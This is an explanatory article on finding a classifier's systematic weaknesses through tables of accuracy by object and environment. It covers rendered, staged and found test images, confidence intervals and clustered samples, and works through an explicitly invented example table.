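# Finding a classifier's systematic weaknesses from accuracy by object and environment, and where averages mislead

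## What a table of accuracy by object and environment shows

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "orange" or "teapot". Its accuracy is the percentage of test pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy by object and environment is this percentage calculated separately for each pairing of an object with a place where it is shown. Testers put the results in a table to find the conditions under which the classifier fails.

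Readers need the table because accuracy over a whole test does not show where the errors fall. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives an example in which a system is right on every data point from group A and wrong on every one from group B, yet its overall accuracy is 90% because group A makes up 90% of the data. Real systems can have a less extreme form of this problem. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a program for classifying faces as male or female that also reached 90% accuracy. In a later breakdown, its error rate was 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The overall figure also depends on what goes into the test. Burnell and colleagues point out that accuracy would have been much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces, without any change in the program's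 ability.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *CB-SLICE* that models with strong average results still fail systematically on particular groups of images, and they cite skin-lesion classifiers that do consistently worse on melanoma. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, on rendered scenes of chess and poker. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 counted chess pieces very accurately up to five. With larger numbers, it tended to count slightly too many chess pieces, but it counted far too few poker cards. A single accuracy figure for both games would combine these opposite errors.

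The table should have a separate axis for an object's surroundings because models use them to identify the object. Burnell and colleagues describe a vision system that was excellent at telling ships from horses but turned out to rely on the background, or on watermarks naming the source of the picture. Whether the surroundings will raise or lower accuracy is hard to predict, so a tester has to measure the effect for the model being tested. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA correctly identified 71% of objects when they stood alone on a masked background but only 62% in the full scene, while InternVL identified 76% alone and 91% in the scene.

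### The terms and an invented example

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes this analysis of accuracy by object and environment, and introduces a system, also called 3DB, that renders objects in chosen environments and tests a vision model on the images. The system's dashboard has separate views for single failures, each object, and averages over all objects and environments.

An *object* is the thing the classifier has to recognise, usually a single member of its class, such as one 3D model of a mug or one physical mug. Leclerc and colleagues showed ResNet-18, a small network from 2015, a rendered bowl in an easy pose on a plain white background, and it gave the right label 17.5% of the time. It reached 84% on photographs of bowls from ImageNet, the collection its training images came from, so the low score on that one bowl did not mean the network could not recognise bowls.

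An *environment* is the surroundings in which an object appears, including the backdrop and often the lighting. In 3DB, for example, the backdrop also lights the object. A result for an environment therefore reflects the combined effect of everything in it. A *cell* pairs one object with one environment and gives the share of those images that the classifier gets right. A *marginal average*, named for its place in the table's margin, is the mean of a row or column of cells. It gives one object's accuracy over all environments, or one environment's accuracy over all objects.

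In the conference version of their paper, Leclerc and colleagues (2022) list using one object in one environment as a limitation, since a fully realistic scene may need more than a single object and a background. This simplification also makes a table possible, because every image belongs to exactly one cell.

The numbers in the table below are invented, and kept small enough to check by hand. The entries are an imaginary classifier's accuracies, in per cent, on seven objects in five environments, with 100 images per cell.

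| Object | Yard | Field | Hall | Mountain | Pier | Object's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 92 | 90 | 86 | 90 | 79 | 87.4 |
| Orange | 88 | 84 | 70 | 22 | 30 | 58.8 |
| Lemon | 86 | 82 | 60 | 80 | 28 | 67.2 |
| Shoe | 80 | 78 | 72 | 76 | 40 | 69.2 |
| Drill | 70 | 66 | 60 | 66 | 30 | 58.4 |
| Teapot | 74 | 72 | 64 | 70 | 34 | 62.8 |
| Mug | 20 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 13.2 |
| **Environment's average** | 72.9 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 35 | **59.6** |

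The 59.6% in the corner of the table is the overall accuracy, with 2,085 of 3,500 labels correct. A classifier that scored close to 60% in each of the 35 cells would have the same overall accuracy but need quite different repairs. If the tester had left out Pier, the same classifier would have scored 65.7%.

### Three patterns visible by eye

**Accuracy is poor in Pier for nearly every object.** Pier's average is 35, against 60 for the next lowest environments, and it has the lowest accuracy in every row except Orange's. Shoe, Drill and Teapot are each 40 points lower in Pier than in Yard, and Orange and Lemon are each 58 points lower. Ball is the exception, since it drops only 13 points and still reaches 79.

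**The classifier does badly on mugs in every environment.** Mug has the lowest accuracy in every column and averages 13.2%, while every other object averages at least 58%. Its accuracy varies from 4% in Pier to 20% in Yard, but even in Yard the classifier gets four out of five mug images wrong.

**Accuracy is only 22 for Orange in Mountain.** Orange scores 88 in Yard and 84 in Field, and every object except Orange and Mug scores between 66 and 90 in Mountain. The problem is the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. The marginal averages barely reflect it. Mountain's average is 60, the same as Hall's, and Orange's average of 58.8 is within half a point of Drill's, though Drill's row contains nothing unusual. Orange also scores poorly in Pier, at 30, but so do Drill, at 30, and Lemon, at 28.

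A tester using 3DB's three views would find these patterns in different places. Pier stands out in the averages over all objects, and Mug stands out in the view for that object. Orange in Mountain is harder to spot, because the averages dilute its failures and the individual failures appear among all the others. For such cases, the dashboard by Leclerc and colleagues also has a heat map, in which the user picks two of the varied settings as axes and can open the images behind any cell.

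The patterns in the example come from results that Leclerc and colleagues obtained with ResNet-18, using 3D models from 16 classes in 20 environments. Average accuracy on the "gray pier" backdrop was a fifth of that on "factory yard". Accuracy depended on the background much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. The network also failed on a particular combination, the orange at twofold zoom in one well-lit mountain scene, though it was generally very accurate on the orange at that zoom. ResNet-18 got 69.8% on ImageNet's own validation images and is long out of date, so these results are useful now as illustrations of the method.

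This layout is still in use. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) is a benchmark for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It puts each of 33 classes, from African elephant to warplane, in front of every background on its list, which includes water, snow, forest, desert and indoor settings. Its rows are classes, while the rows in the table above are single objects, but both tables are read the same way.

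A bad pairing of object and environment is hard to identify without the full grid. *ORIC* (2025) reports a small controlled study with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a certain object. The researchers kept each picture and its correct answer but swapped the object in the question, so that the answer went against what the scene suggested. Four large vision-language models did well on the original questions. On the altered ones, their macro F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false sightings, dropped to around 60. The pictures were identical, so the scenes alone cannot explain the drop, but some of the new objects may be hard to recognise in any scene. In the invented table, one can check this for Orange by looking along its row.

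### When a low number is a systematic vulnerability

A *systematic vulnerability* is a condition under which the classifier repeatedly does worse on fresh images. A related term in the research literature is *error slice*. A slice is any subset of the test images that share a property, such as all images in Pier or all images of Mug. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) describe a systematic failure as one where a model consistently underperforms on a coherent subset of the data, and they call that subset an error slice.

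How low is too low depends on the comparison, and here definitions differ. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the slice with everything. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, its condition reads

error rate in the slice > overall error rate + ε,

where ε is a margin that the tester chooses. The overall error rate in the example is 40.4%. Pier has 65%, Mug 86.8% and Orange in Mountain 78%, so all three pass with a margin of 20 points. Mountain as a whole has an error rate of 40% and fails the condition at any margin, although it contains one of the worst cells in the table.

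Liu and colleagues compare images of the same class with and without an attribute to see whether the error rate is much higher with it. Mug in Yard has an error rate of 80%, which is very high compared with the whole table. But Mug does better in Yard than in the other four environments, where its error rate is 88.5%, so this result is no reason to suspect a problem with Yard. The same-class comparison is the better one for judging an environment because it keeps an object's difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of the environment.

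Comparing an object's error rate in one environment with its error rate elsewhere doesn't show whether the classifier also does badly on other objects in that environment. Orange has an error rate of 78% in Mountain and 32% elsewhere, and Lemon has 72% in Pier and 23% elsewhere. These two cases look much alike, but the table's columns show that the classifier does badly on most other objects in Pier and fine on most other objects in Mountain.

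Differences between cells can also arise by chance. The definition in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* concerns a classifier's error rate over all images of a given kind, but a tester sees only a sample. Konforti and colleagues warn that some of the slices a search finds reflect noisy failures rather than systematic ones. Burnell and colleagues add that cutting data into smaller pieces makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a finding, and this table splits the data into 35 cells. Drill scores 70 in Yard and 66 in Field, which may reflect a real difference between the two places or just which 100 images went into each cell. For comparison, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives a 95% interval of 74 to 89 for a score of 83 on 100 questions.

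A tester reading such a table has to work out which patterns would recur with new images, and whether low accuracy in a cell is due to the object, the environment or the combination of the two. Both are hard to judge by eye in a real table, which has more rows and noisier numbers than this one.

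## How the table is filled: rendered, staged and found images

The accuracy in each cell depends on which images the tester uses. A tester can render them from 3D models, stage them by photographing real objects in chosen places, or find them among existing photographs. These sources differ in cost, realism, and how well they let the tester vary an object independently of its surroundings.

### From a 3D model to a logged prediction

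Leclerc and colleagues describe five steps for testing a classifier with 3DB. The tester first collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, along with a set of environments. The team took some of its own models from YCB, a set of everyday items for robotics research, and made others by scanning objects bought online. Each environment is a panoramic photograph that also records how bright each part of the scene was, so the backdrop can light the object.

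In the second step, the tester decides what else may vary from image to image. 3DB has more than ten *controls* for this, including the object's orientation and the camera's zoom. Some controls change the scene before rendering, while others change the rendered image, for instance by adding noise. The tester gives each control a fixed value or a range.

In the third step, 3DB runs a separate search for each pairing of an object with an environment, so each search fills one cell of the table. In a random search, the program draws a value for every control from its range, renders the scene, and repeats this as many times as the tester specifies. A grid search uses evenly spaced values instead. Loading the classifier is listed as the fourth step, but the tester has to do it before the search can run.

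For every image, 3DB can log the object, the environment, the control settings and the classifier's prediction. 3DB's getting-started guide includes a short script that groups these records by environment and calculates the accuracy in each. Grouping them by object as well gives the accuracy for each cell of the table. A tester who finds a cell with low accuracy can use the logged settings to regroup its images by zoom or orientation without rendering new ones.

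A separate file matches the 3D models with ImageNet's labels, which determines whether a prediction counts as correct. In the guide's example, only the classifier's top prediction counts. ImageNet has separate labels for "coffee mug" and "cup", so the tester has to decide beforehand whether predicting "cup" for a mug is an error.

### The number of images in a cell

The background study by Leclerc and colleagues crossed 16 classes with 20 environments, giving 320 cells. They randomized the object's position, orientation and scale. The paper's appendix lists 19 models, including two toy power drills, and its table of accuracies has separate columns for "drill" and "power drill", so it is safer to treat each of the 16 classes as a single object than as a whole class.

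The team had 408 panoramic environments but used only 20 of them here, to save computing time. Crossing all 408 with 16 objects would have made 6,528 cells. At about 15 seconds per image with a complex background, rendering 100 images per cell one after another would have taken 113 days. The team did use all 408 environments for one object, a coffee mug. That row shows how accuracy on the mug varies by environment, but not whether the environments that lower accuracy on the mug also lower it on a lemon.

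Leclerc and colleagues do not report the number of images per cell. The configuration files in 3DB's *blog demo*, a public code repository, are for a smaller experiment that shows one cup on various backgrounds. The shared base file sets 100 random draws per search, and the file for the background experiment replaces this with 20. The published study may have used different numbers. A cell's accuracy can change only in steps of five percentage points with 20 images, or one point with 100.

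The configuration files are also easy to misread because two settings are named "samples". According to 3DB's *Writing a configuration file*, the one under the search policy sets the number of random draws. The one under rendering, 16 in the demo, concerns ray tracing, the simulation of light that produces each picture, and doesn't affect the number of images.

A cell's accuracy is an average over the ranges the tester sets for the controls. In the background demo, the zoom varies from 0.7 to 1.3, so a table made with these settings could not include the failure that Leclerc and colleagues found for the orange at twofold zoom. The background demo also lacks the texture demo's control that pins the object to the ground, so the cup can hang in mid-air at any angle. Such images help show what a classifier can tolerate, but a tester who wants to know how it will do on mugs standing on tables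 needs narrower ranges.

If 3DB draws random poses for each cell independently, one cell may by chance get more awkward angles than its neighbour, and the resulting difference in accuracy will look like an effect of the environment. A grid search avoids this by using the same poses in every cell, but the number of images grows quickly. Five values for each of the three axes of rotation make 125 images per cell, and adding five zoom levels makes 625. Drawing one random list of poses and using it for every cell also avoids the problem and needs fewer images.

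### Which combinations to include

A *factor* is anything the tester varies, and the table has two factors, the object and the environment. A *fully crossed* design includes every combination of the factors' values. 3DB's background study crosses objects with environments and chooses the pose at random.

*PUG* (2023) introduces a family of datasets from Meta, rendered with the video-game engine Unreal. One of them, PUG: Animals, crosses 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles in 215,040 images. A table of animals by backgrounds would have 4,480 cells, each with 48 images, one for every combination of size, texture and camera angle. Three of the four textures are artificial, such as grass covering the animal, so a tester interested in animals that look normal would keep only 12 images per cell.

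*PUG* argues that if a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the change of background must have caused the failure, because the elephant is the same 3D model in both. This holds if the size, texture and camera angle also match, which a crossed design guarantees. The cause is then the environment as a whole, because the comparison does not separate the effect of the museum's light from that of its walls.

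A more recent crossed design has the same limit. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (Jeon, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on FactorAtlas, a set of 23,040 rendered images. The set crosses eight shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, and shows each of the 960 combinations in 24 settings. A tester can therefore check whether a model does worse on striped cubes than its results for stripes and for cubes would suggest. But pose, viewpoint, lighting and background all change together between settings, so if accuracy is low in one setting, the tester can't tell from FactorAtlas which of these is responsible.

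Crossing all the factors takes many more images as the number of factors grows, and the usual way to save images is to change one factor at a time. If a tester tried all seven objects from the invented table in Yard, and then only Ball in the other four environments, this would take 11 cells instead of 35. Ball scores two points lower in Mountain than in Yard, so the tester would expect Orange to fall from 88 to about 86 there, but it scores 22. Pier would also seem fairly harmless because Ball drops only 13 points there, although Shoe drops 40. This design can't reveal an interaction between object and environment, and even the apparent difficulty of an environment depends on which object the tester used.

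PUG: ImageNet is a large dataset of this kind, with 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes. Each model appears in 122 images, for a total of 88,328. In 64 of the 122, only the background changes, and the pose, size, texture and light stay at their defaults. In most of the others, the background is a plain salt flat and one other factor changes.

The table of objects by environments is therefore complete, but it has only one image per cell, so each accuracy is either 0% or 100%. When an object is misclassified in one cell, the cause could be the background itself or only its combination with the default pose, and there is no second pose to test this. Pooling the objects in a class gives about five images per cell, which is enough for a first look at which classes are often misclassified against which backgrounds. Because no image combines a new background with a new size or pose, the dataset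 cannot be used to test whether a background is worse for small or tilted objects. For the same reason, it would have missed the orange that was misclassified only at twofold zoom in one mountain scene.

The choice of defaults can also distort comparisons between factors. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, scores 29.5% on PUG: ImageNet when the background varies, 35.7% when the size varies and 13.6% when the light varies. The low score with coloured light may be partly due to the background, because those images use an opera house instead of the salt flat.

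*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 54,000 question-and-answer pairs to test whether vision-language models can see a person in a rendered scene and name what the person is doing. It varies the distance, lighting, scene, camera position, pose and clothing, and balances each factor separately. Each of the three distances, for instance, appears about equally often. The images do not have to include every combination of these factors. Distance, lighting, scene and camera position alone have 1,152 combinations.

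Using equal numbers of images for each distance or scene makes their averages easier to compare, because no single value dominates the test. But the factors can still be correlated. If a test has 100 images of a ball, all in a yard, and 100 images of a mug, all on a pier, it is balanced by object and by environment, but it can't show whether the mug or the pier caused a low score. Random sampling makes such an extreme case very unlikely in a large test. Pairs of factors with few values, such as distance and light, will probably have enough images in every combination to show an interaction. For more detailed combinations, the tester has to count the images to check that there are enough.

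### Staged and found photographs

A classifier usually has to work on photographs, and rendered images may differ from them in ways that affect its accuracy. Staging photographs is one way to get realistic images while keeping some control. For ObjectNet, published in 2019, Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at home, in specified rooms and at specified angles. *PUG* counts ObjectNet among the datasets that vary particular factors in natural images, and argues that such datasets look realistic but lack precise control.

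Each household supplies its own objects as well as its own rooms, which makes differences in accuracy hard to interpret. The cell for mugs in kitchens covers many different mugs in many kitchens, under different lighting. If accuracy is lower there than for mugs in bedrooms, kitchens may be harder, or the people who photographed their kitchens may have owned more unusual mugs. With enough households these differences should average out, but no single failure can be traced to the room.

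A tester can avoid this by taking the same objects to every place. Filling a table the size of the invented one would mean carrying seven objects to five places and taking 3,500 photographs. The light outdoors would still change during the work. Matching a pose by hand is also slow. When Leclerc and colleagues recreated some of their renderings in a real studio, they built a phone app to help line up the objects.

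Found photographs need no staging, but the tester can only use combinations of objects and surroundings that people have already photographed. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched the web for ten classes of object under unusual conditions, with queries such as "car+hotdog". They wanted only one thing to be unusual in each photograph, such as the object's shape, its surroundings or the weather, so they removed by hand any photograph with more than one. They left out bottles and televisions because they could not find enough suitable images.

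The remaining classes still had uneven numbers of images, even after the team searched for more images of the rare ones. For unusual weather, the dataset has 262 images of aeroplanes, 15 of dining tables and 12 of sofas. Of its 1,282 weather images, 94% show vehicles or boats, so average accuracy over all of them is a poor measure of accuracy on furniture. More searching would not fully correct the imbalance, because people rarely photograph sofas in the snow.

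When such photographs do exist, they are likely to be unusual in other ways too. A sofa in the snow is also outdoors, and it may be an old one that somebody has thrown out. Filtering by hand removes the obvious cases, but some conditions nearly always occur together. *PUG* makes a similar criticism of NICO++, a collection of photographs that groups objects by context. Every image has a different background, so it is never clear whether a model fails because of the context or because of the particular object.

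Found images can also take a lot of work to label. Zhao and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per image to draw a box around the object and mark its 3D pose, or around 2,000 hours for the 7,983 images they collected. In a rendered dataset, the labels come from the settings used to make each image. Rendering all of PUG: Animals took about an hour on 64 graphics processors, not counting the work of choosing and preparing the 3D models.

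Rendering is the most practical way to fill every cell of an object-by-environment table under matched conditions. Photographs are better for checking afterwards whether the weaknesses also appear outside the simulation.

### Checking that the object is recognisable

Before blaming an environment for a low score, a tester should know how well the classifier does on the object in an easy setting. Leclerc and colleagues rendered each of their 3D models in a simple pose on a plain white background and compared ResNet-18's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs of the same class. The results for eight of the 3D models follow.

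| 3D model | Accuracy on white background (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |

Six of the eight objects score higher on the white background than in photographs, as might be expected with nothing else in the picture. The bowl and the mug score lower. Leclerc and colleagues write that their object models were correctly classified "at a reasonable rate" on the white background, but that is hard to accept for these two. The mug's clean accuracy is only 13.4%, which leaves little room for a bad environment to lower it, so the mug's row is a poor place to look for the effects of backgrounds.

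The bowl's low score comes from a single scan of one bowl, drawn by one renderer. The scan may have lowered the score, since Leclerc and colleagues note that scanning tends to store reflections as part of an object's colour. But when they later compared renderings with real photographs, the bowl and the mug were among the objects for which the two agreed best. This suggests that these particular items may really be hard for the network, at least from the angles the team used.

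To make a claim about bowls in general, a tester needs several bowls of different shapes and materials. PUG: ImageNet has nearly five 3D models per class on average, so a tester can see whether one of them causes a class's low score. PUG: Animals has only one 3D model for each animal, so a low score for its elephant could be due to that particular model or to elephants in general, as with the low score for 3DB's bowl.

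PUG: ImageNet needs a separate check because its 3D models come from an online library and vary a lot in quality. ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on ImageNet's photographs and 29.5% on the PUG: ImageNet images with varied backgrounds. Much of this gap probably comes from the 3D models or the way they are rendered rather than the backgrounds, since the network reaches only 35.7% on the plain salt flat when only the object's size varies.

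Some of a classifier's errors may occur on images that nobody could label because the object is hidden. *PUG*, for example, notes that it did not filter out views in which something blocks the object. Yee and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their night scenes by collecting human judgements on whether the person was visible in 2,000 images, then using them to train a program that labelled the remaining night images. A tester can then separate images in which the model missed a visible person from those in which the person could not be seen.

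For models that work with text, the wording of the label also needs checking. Jeon and colleagues tested how well seven vision-language models identified the surface pattern in an image. The models averaged 59.8% accuracy when they compared each image with the patterns' names, and 90.7% when the researchers replaced each name with an average taken from example images. In many of the errors with names, then, the model could distinguish the pattern but didn't match it to the right name. A tester should use the same wording in every cell of the table, and a low row doesn't prove that the model can't tell the object apart from others.

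An object that fails the check on a white background can still be worth keeping, because some models, such as InternVL, recognise more objects in full scenes than on a masked background. It is better to keep the row and report the clean accuracy beside it. In the invented table, Mug averages 13.2%. If it also scored about 15% on plain white, the tester would have little reason to think the five environments caused the errors, and would next try a different mug.

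## How much of a cell's accuracy is chance

A cell's *sampling error* is the difference between its measured accuracy and its true accuracy. A tester needs to know how large this error usually is before looking for a cause of any gap between two cells.

Suppose the classifier would get a share p of all possible images in a cell right. Score each image 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and has probability p, while a wrong one lies p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

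p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent images add up, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the accuracy and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of a cell's measured accuracy is 15.5 percentage points with 10 images, 11 with 20 (the number per cell in 3DB's background demo), 4.9 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. Accuracy needs large samples because each image contributes only one bit of information, right or wrong. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) contrasts accuracy with measures of how well a program outlines a structure in a scan, which use information from nearly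 every pixel.

The formula also helps when comparing two cells, such as Drill's 70% in Yard and 66% in Field. If the cells are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is 6.6 points, so chance could easily produce a four-point gap. If the tester used the same list of poses in both places, subtracting the scores pose by pose gives a more precise comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for two language models that answer the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for two environments. If the scores in Yard and Field had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 4.7 points, which is still larger than the gap.

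### An interval for one cell

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version, the *Wald interval*, is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The classifier got 22 of 100 images right for Orange in Mountain, which gives an interval from 14% to 30%.

The Wald interval is unreliable when a cell has few images or its accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the classifier gets none of 10 images right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, although ten failures are too few to establish that the classifier never succeeds. If it gets two of 10 right, the interval extends down to −5%, which is not a possible accuracy.

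These problems arise because the Wald interval calculates the standard error from the measured accuracy, which is itself uncertain. The *Wilson interval* considers each possible true accuracy in turn, calculates the standard error it would have, and keeps it if the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives

(np̂ + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4) / (n + z²),

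where p̂ is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96. For Orange in Mountain, np̂ is 22 and z² is 3.84. The middle of the interval is 23.92/103.84, or 23.0%, and the half-width is 1.96 × √18.12/103.84, or 8.0 points. The interval therefore runs from about 15% to 31%. To check the upper limit, a true accuracy of 31% would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and the measured 22% lies just under two of these below it.

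Even 31% is far below the 66% that Drill scores in Mountain, so the choice of 100 images is very unlikely to explain Orange's low score. Ten images would have left much more doubt, since the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51% with two right and from 0% to 28% with none right.

Simulations favour the Wilson interval for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with high accuracies and fewer than 50 cases, the textbook interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed much closer to 95% in both studies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust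 the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, use it in a toolbox for comparing a medical image classifier's accuracy across groups of patients.

Miller recommends the textbook (Wald) interval, but it and the Wilson interval converge as the number of images grows. For Orange in Mountain, they differ by only about a point. The choice matters for cells with 10 or 20 images and for very low accuracies, such as Mug's 4% in Pier, where the Wald interval is 0.2% to 7.8% and the Wilson interval is 1.6% to 9.8%.

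A tester can also start from the precision needed and work out how many cases that requires. Using the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's, Anglin calculates that at a true accuracy of 70%, an interval of plus or minus five points requires 320 cases, and one of plus or minus 2.5 points requires 1,288. For all 35 cells of the invented table, that would be 11,200 or 45,080 images. At 3DB's 15 seconds per image, rendering them one after another would take about two or eight days.

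### The spread that chance produces

If the classifier's true accuracy were exactly 60% in every cell, the measured accuracies would still vary by chance. With 10 images per cell, the middle half of them would span about 1.35 standard errors, or 21 points. This span is the interquartile range, which a boxplot draws as the height of its box. (Accuracy on ten images can only be a multiple of 10%, so in practice the box would usually run from 50% to 70%.) The box would be about 7 points high with 100 images per cell, and about 2 points high with 1,000.

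Among 35 cells with 10 images each, chance would also produce about two that score 30% or less, and a tester could easily mistake one of them for a failure like Orange's in Mountain.

To find out how much a classifier's accuracy really varies, a tester can subtract the noise. The measured accuracies in a row differ partly because the true accuracies differ and partly because of sampling error. These two sources are independent, so their variances add up, and

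true variance ≈ observed variance − mean of p(1 − p)/n.

Ball's accuracies are 92, 90, 86, 90 and 79, with a mean of 87.4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 107.2, and dividing by four (one less than the number of environments) gives an observed variance of 26.8 squared points. The variance expected from chance, p(1 − p)/n, averages 10.8 squared points across the five cells. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves about 16. The table below gives the same calculation for three more objects, and its last column shows the noise to expect with only 10 images per cell.

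| Object | Observed variance | Noise, 100 images per cell | Estimated true variance | True spread (points) | Noise, 10 images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 26.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 108 |
| Mug | 47.2 | 11.1 | 36.1 | 6.0 | 111 |
| Drill | 264.8 | 22.2 | 242.6 | 15.6 | 222 |
| Orange | 949.2 | 16.6 | 932.6 | 30.5 | 166 |

The true spread is the square root of the estimated true variance. Chance accounts for 40% of the observed variance for Ball and less than 2% for Orange. The rest of Ball's variance comes from Pier. Ball's accuracies in the other four environments have a variance of 6.3, less than the 9.4 that sampling error alone would produce on average, so there is no sign that balls are harder to classify in Hall than in Yard.

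With 10 images per cell, the expected noise for Ball would be 108 squared points, four times the variance observed with 100 images. Ball's observed variance would then average about 124, and a tester who did not subtract the noise would think its accuracy depended heavily on the environment. For Orange, the noise would still be much smaller than the true variance. Ten images per cell are therefore enough to show that the environment affects accuracy for Orange, but too few to show it for Ball.

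The subtraction is only approximate. With five environments, the observed variance is very uncertain. Assuming a bell curve, its 95% interval runs from about a third to eight times the estimate. The estimated noise can also exceed the observed variance, which makes the estimate of the true variance negative. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) replaces a negative estimate with zero. A zero means the test found no differences beyond chance, though a larger test might. The formula also assigns no noise to a cell with 0 or 10 right out of 10, so it underestimates the noise in small tests with many extreme cells.

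### When 100 images are worth fewer

All these calculations assume that the images are independent. This is reasonable for a claim about one object in one environment over the chosen range of poses if the tester draws a new random pose for each image. It is wrong if the images come in groups, such as neighbouring frames from a video of a mug on a turntable. The classifier tends to get such frames all right or all wrong, so each additional frame adds little information.

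Near-duplicates are easy to produce by accident. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts two photographs as near-duplicates if they show the same object in the same pose. By this standard, ten copies of one rendering with different amounts of added noise are one image and nine near-duplicates. Reusing an image generator's seed, the number that sets its random starting point, can cause a similar problem. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that the seed strongly influences the style and layout of a generated picture. If a tester makes 100 images from 10 seeds by changing a word or two of the prompt, the result may be ten groups of similar images.

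The loss of information depends on the size of the groups, B, and on the *intra-class correlation*, ρ. This is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and it is 1 when all images in a group give the same result. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would be equally informative, is about

n / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, in groups of 20 with a ρ of 0.6, carry only about as much information as 48 independent segments. If the 100 images of Orange in Mountain were 10 near-copies of each of 10 poses, with the same ρ, they would carry about as much information as 16 independent images, and the Wilson interval would widen from 15–31% to 8–47%. Anglin's simulations show that a tester should also correct for the small number of groups. With ten groups, this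 correction widens the interval to 7–51%.

A tester seldom knows ρ in advance, but can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. For a cell with 10 poses, a program draws 10 poses at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the images for each one, and calculates the accuracy. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the accuracies. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) does this with 681 colonoscopy images, resampling the 273 video sequences they came from.

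This method also needs a reasonable number of groups. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. Also resampling the texts within each person, and adding an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer, raised that figure to 94.7% with 20 people. However, this adjusted method gave unnecessarily wide intervals when each person contributed only about three texts.

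If the tester uses the same 100 poses in every environment, images in different cells are related too. This makes comparisons between environments more precise, as with Drill, but makes the average for a whole row less precise than an average of 500 independent images. Miller reports a similar case with MGSM, a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. Treating 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. To estimate the uncertainty of a row average, the tester should therefore resample poses and keep each pose's images from all five environments together.

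A vision-language model may answer the same question differently each time, but ten answers about one image should not be counted as tests of ten images. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps all repetitions for an image together when resampling, and warns that Wilson intervals on the separate repetitions would be too narrow.

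Even a hundred random poses of one mug form a single group when the claim is about mugs in general. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for this situation, and under it the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ were 0.1, 100 images of the mug would be worth about nine images of different mugs. Another 900 would raise that to slightly less than ten, so adding a second mug would help much more.

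### Pulling noisy cells towards the average

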